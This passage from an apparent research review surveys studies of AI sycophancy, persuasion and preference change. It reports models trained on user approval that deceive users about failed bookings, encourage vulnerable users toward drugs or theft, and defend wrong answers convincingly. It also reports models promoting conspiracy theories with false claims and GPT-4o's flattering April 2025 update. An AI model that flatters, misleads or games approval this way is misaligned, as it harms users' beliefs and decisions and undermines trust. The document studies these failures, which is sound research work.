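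Shortening the AI's planning period also has mixed effects. In the news example, changing the reader and leaving her alone give the same total over two days (2 against 2), but changing her gives a higher total over three (4 against 3). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. When the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will always make the change if its planning period is long enough. But a short planning period encourages clickbait, which gets more clicks today and loses the site its readers' trust later. A longer period would take that loss into account.

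### The same numbers with a different story

Five of the eight objectives protect the news reader, but that may not be enough reason for a designer to choose one of them. Suppose the person is instead a man who has hardly left his flat since an illness. By his present preferences, a quiet evening at home scores 1. An AI could persuade him to go on a short outing, which scores 0, and he would then come to enjoy evenings with friends. Those evenings score 2 by his new preferences but −1 by his old ones.

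The numbers are the same, but in this case many people would want the AI to encourage the change. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples, and conclude that we may not be able to identify the right objective from the mathematics alone. This is the model's most important result, and it holds however easily real people change, as long as good and bad changes can produce the same pattern of scores.

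The model leaves out what each person would want on reflection, which is the test for value corruption. A designer could add this as a privileged reward, which would make the AI similar to the one Dai proposed, which answers to idealised people. But the designer would still have to find out what those idealised people want. The model also includes only preferences that a person could come to have, and the preferences of a perfectly reflective version of that person may not be among them.

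Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences and how they change. This assumption matters less than two others. No real system has such knowledge, but assuming it strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge.

One assumption is that scores based on different preferences are comparable. The total of 18 is better than 10 only if a point means the same to the woman before and after she changes. Recommenders satisfy this assumption crudely, because they count every click the same however she has changed. If the score is meant to measure how well her life is going, it is unclear what would make the points comparable.

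The other is that we can clearly describe what would have happened without the AI. Three of the objectives that protect the reader depend on this. A company might estimate it for a new app by studying people who don't use the app. For someone who has talked to AI systems every day since childhood, in a society where everyone else has too, there may be no sensible answer.

The model's reward functions also can't directly express people's preferences about how they change. The man in the flat may have asked for help becoming more sociable, but the woman never asked for a taste for anger. An AI that took such preferences into account could treat the two cases differently without a complete theory of what is good for people, at least if it hadn't influenced the preferences themselves.

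### A chatbot that agrees with a rational user

An AI can also change what a person believes without changing what she wants. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who wants to know whether a claim is true. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given her assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

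Suppose she is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current beliefs. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view.
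3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her new probability for each view is proportional to her old probability multiplied by the chance of hearing that report if the view were true.

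In the basic version, she doesn't know that the chatbot can be sycophantic. She treats every report as true evidence chosen at random, so a report that supports the false view multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of certainty a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1.

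With an impartial chatbot, users can still spiral through bad luck, but the calculated chance is below 1%. When π is 1, the chatbot invents support for whatever users say, so the opinion they happen to state first tends to determine what they end up believing, and half of them spiral. Even when π is 0.1, spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invents claims at random also causes spirals, but fewer, because its errors don't follow the user's opinions.

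The user's false belief about vaccines comes from a loop in which she expresses a doubt, the sycophantic chatbot supports it, and she becomes more likely to express it again. This happens even though the chatbot has no view about vaccines and isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Only true statements, or a warning

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, though it could still choose which of its two true pieces of evidence to report. The restriction reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them.

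A short calculation shows how true statements can mislead her. An impartial chatbot reports misleading evidence 40% of the time. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it reports misleading evidence only when both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. Once she puts the chance that vaccines are dangerous above about 71%, the next true report is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. If she starts at 50%, she passes that point after receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones.

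Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot two pieces of evidence to keep the simulation simple. With ten pieces, it could support the false view with a true statement more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot can draw on far more facts, so forbidding false statements may protect users less than the simulation suggests.

The researchers also tested a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She estimates this rate, π, during the conversation and discounts the chatbot's reports accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common when π was 0.6 or higher, because such frequent sycophancy is easy to notice.

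Combining the two remedies also left some risk. When the user had been warned, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the one that invented claims, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

The warned user's remaining risk is small, however, because an ideal Bayesian with correct assumptions can't often be both very confident and wrong. If such users start at 50%, at most about 1% of them can ever reach 99% confidence in the false view, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The high rates of delusion therefore depend on the user being wrong about how the chatbot chooses its evidence. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter with so many users, since 0.1% of a billion people is a million.

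### Whether real conversations fit the model

How often chatbots are sycophantic depends on what researchers count. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues that suggest a sycophancy rate (π) of 50% to 70%. But in the same research, after a user disagreed, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether people make the naive user's mistake. In their own Bayesian model, a chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's guess were correct. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence becomes increasingly confident without getting closer to the truth.

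They recruited 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences, with different instructions for different groups:

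| How the chatbot chose sequences | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No specific instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No specific instruction | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and raised their confidence by a similar amount. So people don't automatically correct for a chatbot's choice of examples, at least in a five-minute puzzle where they have little reason to be suspicious. Someone making an important decision might be more careful or check other sources. Neither Bayesian model includes friends, doctors or newspapers, and contact with them could break the loop.

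Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions. A statistical model in which influence runs both ways fitted the messages significantly better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. Users were more likely to endorse a delusion after the chatbot had endorsed one, even allowing for what they had said before.

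This is evidence for the feedback that Chandra and colleagues assume, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could affect what both the user and the chatbot say. Many participants also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they don't represent ordinary users.

Mehta and colleagues also found that the strongest accumulated influence in the real conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model leaves this influence out. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it supports her doubts about a delusion as soon as she expresses them. A real chatbot may instead go on defending the delusion.

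## Persuasion experiments, 2023 to 2026

In most persuasion experiments, researchers give an AI a position and tell it to persuade people, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user. Several teams have also checked whether the AI's claims were true, which matters for Dai's worry about arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong.

### Early results

At first, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. In 2023, Huang and Wang reviewed 121 randomised experiments and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles could shift their attitudes and intentions.

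*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human opponents in short written debates. Each of 900 participants was assigned to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before the debate and immediately after it.

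When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without the data. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because when one of the two is more persuasive, it is GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812). Without the data, GPT-4's lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

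The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is still large, but one that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the data had no effect, so the experiment doesn't establish that personalisation helped. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

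Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories, a use of AI that most people would welcome. The 2,190 participants each believed a conspiracy theory. They explained the theory and their evidence for it, and the AI answered that evidence directly. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. In experiments of this kind, people who talk to the AI about an unrelated subject hardly change their beliefs.

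A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But a 20% reduction in belief takes someone from 80% sure to 64% sure, and Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reported that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

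These studies showed little about why AI changes people's minds. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the possible causes separately, using 19 models and 707 political issues.

The effect of a model's size on persuasion is hard to isolate, because companies also train their larger models differently. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models of very different sizes on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these, a tenfold increase in the computation used to build the model went with a persuasive effect 1.83 percentage points larger. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

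The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no measurable difference, but choosing among several draft replies made them more persuasive. To do this, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's view. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

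This is a small version of the search that worried Dai. It also resembles part of the missing experiment on values, although the subject was politics and participants had no period in which to reflect and hear opposing arguments. The gain was modest, but Hackenburg and colleagues think the search would probably do better if it could choose between replies that use different strategies.

The table compares the gains from several changes. Each baseline is the effect without that change, and most of the baselines come from the version of the paper that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

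| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation used to build the model | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same search, models trained by companies | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Personalisation did little to make the AI more persuasive, even when the researchers trained models on data about people's initial opinions, demographics and politics. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could.

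Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by companies.

### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made an AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Searching for the most persuasive reply lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

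The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive features would raise the effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points, or to 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Such an AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

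False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones weren't more persuasive either. An AI that has to make 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. If so, the loss of accuracy is the kind of unintended harm Dai had in mind, because an operator who sincerely asks for "facts and evidence" gets more falsehoods as a side effect.

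### Persuading voters

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment dealt with a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs.

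In the US experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The AI's inaccuracies weren't evenly spread, even though the researchers had told it to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in a model's knowledge. If a model can draw on more true facts that help one candidate, two campaigns that give it the same instructions to be honest may mislead voters to different degrees.

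### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

An effect of 10 points would matter less if a skilled person could achieve the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether one could in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of them covered ten UK policy questions. Participants typed messages to an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

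The researchers recruited strong human competitors. They held a three-week tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also paid £140 an hour to 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

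| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows compare people with the AI's average across three experiments. The last row compares 43 returning debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI, studying their earlier conversations and reading what it would have said in their place. They made 54% more claims afterwards, but weren't significantly more persuasive than before.

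Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI. Among those who talked to human persuaders, 24% to 34% did, depending on the group of persuaders.

Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This is stronger evidence that information matters than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. The result may also help explain why GPT-4 without personal data didn't clearly beat people in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, who had told it to write only one or two sentences at a time.

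However, the limit doesn't separate the effect of information from other effects of speed. For example, a long, instant reply gives the reader less chance to think of objections. The researchers had also disabled pasting, so persuaders had to write each message during the conversation, whereas a canvasser outside the experiment could send a prepared page of facts.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

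The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group of 341 people who had an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

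This is close to Dai's example of a charity's fundraising AI and a donor with nothing to protect him. But the AI moved people towards a cause that most of them would probably endorse, so the result isn't evidence that the AI corrupted anyone's values. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also very different from giving away a month's wages.

### What lasts outside the experiment

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the positions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation,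 and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

The remaining 1.9 points are small, but larger than the earlier studies would suggest if the effect faded at a constant rate. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If 40% of what was left had survived each further month, only 1% would have remained after five months, and practically nothing after ten. Instead, about 14% remained. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change can last.

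The effect lasted longer in the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because people have less reason to return to a specific theory once they have seen its evidence refuted. By contrast, people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week.

Repeated conversations might maintain the effect. If a monthly conversation always added 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next one, the effect just after each conversation would level off at about 21.5 points (12.9 divided by 0.6). This estimate is probably too high, since people are likely to become harder to persuade each time. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

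Persuasion in a real campaign also depends on how many people talk to the AI. Participants in the experiments had all chosen to join a survey and were paid to have long conversations about politics. If 2% of an electorate had such a conversation with the same AI, the electorate's average opinion would move by only about 0.26 points immediately and 0.04 after ten months. A campaign would have a larger effect if it could reach undecided voters in a close election, but they may be the least willing to spend 14 minutes on politics.

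Stated opinions are also an imperfect guide to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that AI's effects on opinions and behaviour can be unrelated, and that packing a conversation with information is a less effective way to get people to act politically. They also report that campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The experiments can't show how well those campaigns will work, because the participants were already at a screen and ready to talk.

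### Whether the truth has an advantage

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, persuasive AI would tend to make people better informed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

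Almost all the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to lie. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
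| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. So the large effects in the 2024 study weren't simply due to the AI being right. But when the model had no safeguards, very large changes of mind were more common among participants who heard the case against a theory. Of these, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

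Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but not significantly worse at refuting them. In about 15% of conversations, the AI failed to promote the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could select true but suggestive facts and leave out their context, much like the truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model.

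This result seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that false claims added nothing to persuasion. The difference may be due to the subject. Someone arguing about rent control can find facts to support either side, but someone arguing that the moon landing was faked will soon run short of them. An accuracy rule would then protect people best where the facts are clear, and least on moral and political questions where both sides have an honest case.

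The researchers corrected the AI's false claims at the end of each session. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Timely correction works, but for good ethical reasons nobody tested how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. Outside experiments, people rarely get a correction within minutes from whoever misled them.

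Debunking the theories also had more effect than promoting them on the social media posts participants wrote. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. The three models that usually argued for the theories as instructed raised that share by 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people can still act on false beliefs they don't share.

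### An AI that is only trying to help

Researchers told the AIs in these experiments which side to take, so none of the studies measured how an ordinary assistant affects its user's opinion. Such an assistant might explain both sides and leave that opinion roughly unchanged, or move it towards the better-supported view.

But the boundary between helping and persuading isn't always clear. The man who had been paying his brother's rent asked his adviser for the strongest argument. That amounts to an instruction to persuade, but it came from the person whose mind would change. The experiments suggest that a fluent, fact-filled answer could change his view considerably, and that he might not notice a false claim in it. They don't show how much his view would change on a decision he cares about that involves money and his brother.

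Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, but in most conversations it argued against them. Participants' belief in the theories fell by an average of 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The model followed its own judgement, which was better than its instructions. But an AI with a mistaken view of what people owe their relatives might be just as persuasive, and a fact-checker couldn't settle whether that view was right.

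Developers could also make a helpful AI more misleading by rewarding it for seeming informative. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims added as much to participants' sense of having learned something as accurate ones did. Training an assistant on users' ratings of how much they had learned would therefore do little to discourage false claims, even if the developers and users both wanted the truth.

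## Harm in ordinary conversations, 2024 to 2026

Developers already train assistants on signs that people liked an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, usually paid, rate or compare a model's replies, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A company can also use the free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that its users leave. Users can rate advice before they know how it will turn out.

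### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. They chose situations in which a harmful reply might please the user. In one, a user tempted by drugs or violence wants encouragement from a chatbot acting as a therapist. In another, the chatbot tries to book a flight for a user who can't see that the booking tool has failed.

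Before the training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in nearly all of these situations. After a few rounds, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal, told them that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with their political views, however extreme.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of users who preferred sound advice and a minority who preferred encouragement. Background notes on each user contained clues to which group they were in, for example by implying that someone was gullible. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable minority, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still gave everyone else sound advice. A tester who read 50 of its conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

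Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

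The experiment shows what behavior training can produce if some users reward harmful responses. The researchers decided what the simulated users would like, so the results can't show how many real users reward such responses.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models, all small by the standards of 2026. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (rank correlation between size and harm: −0.84), but more when users asked a general chatbot for advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). The therapy prompts described the user's weaknesses openly, but in the other two settings the model had to infer them from the user's writing, which larger models may do better. Further tests linked the opposite trends to this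 difference and to the chatbot's role.

The training method also affects whether harm results. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of every 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could shape the chatbot if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so each model mostly reinforced what it already tended to produce, which preserved some of its original safety. In the therapy setting, the larger models also produced safe replies that earned high ratings. Training on approval therefore doesn't have to produce harm, even with users who would reward harmful replies.

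*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions and randomly assigning real users to one of three versions. Each version received at least a million prompts. The more weight the training gave to these reactions, the more of them users left. The version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, a minor fault that did not prevent users' approval from rising.

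### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, it does so if, before this training, the model's replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than its other replies. If raters preferred to have their mistakes corrected, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

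In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training optimises for reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and each reply that agrees earns a reward 1 point higher than each reply that doesn't. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.72, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time, although the raters' preference hasn't changed.

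Raters seem to prefer replies that match the user's views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of comparisons of replies that Anthropic had collected to train its models. Whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which one people chose, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

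### Answers that only look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

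| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers, but afterwards the reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the judges ran.

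But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the setup. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model didn't receive the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

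Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, made some smaller corrections and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaming the reward. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was meant to have limited information.

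The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they remain a warning about training in which nobody can check the answer. Developers can avoid that problem in a reading test by supplying the whole passage, but it is normal in personal advice, where the AI gets only one side of a quarrel and there is no answer key. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in products that people use.

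### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

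The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several kinds of checks failed to stop the release:

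- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.
- Hands-on testing by experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, though some did say that its behaviour felt slightly off.

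OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It withdrew the whole update but didn't give up training on user ratings, which it still thought were often useful. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes an estimate of how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people it had harmed.

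OpenAI noticed the fault within days because the model flattered so many people. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, there might have been too few complaints to notice.

### Advice about quarrels

Chatbots still tended to favor users after one update was withdrawn. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

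Some of the Reddit users' verdicts may be mistaken, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* mentions a test that doesn't depend on them, in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. In those cases, the models can't have been judging the conflict on its merits, because they affirmed both sides.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply, which either supported what they had done or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise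 or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with an "AI" or "human" label | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

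In the live chat, the effect was about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and half a point for repair. Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly changed either rating. The effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

Users also preferred the sycophantic version. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments, participants in both rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher. They trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

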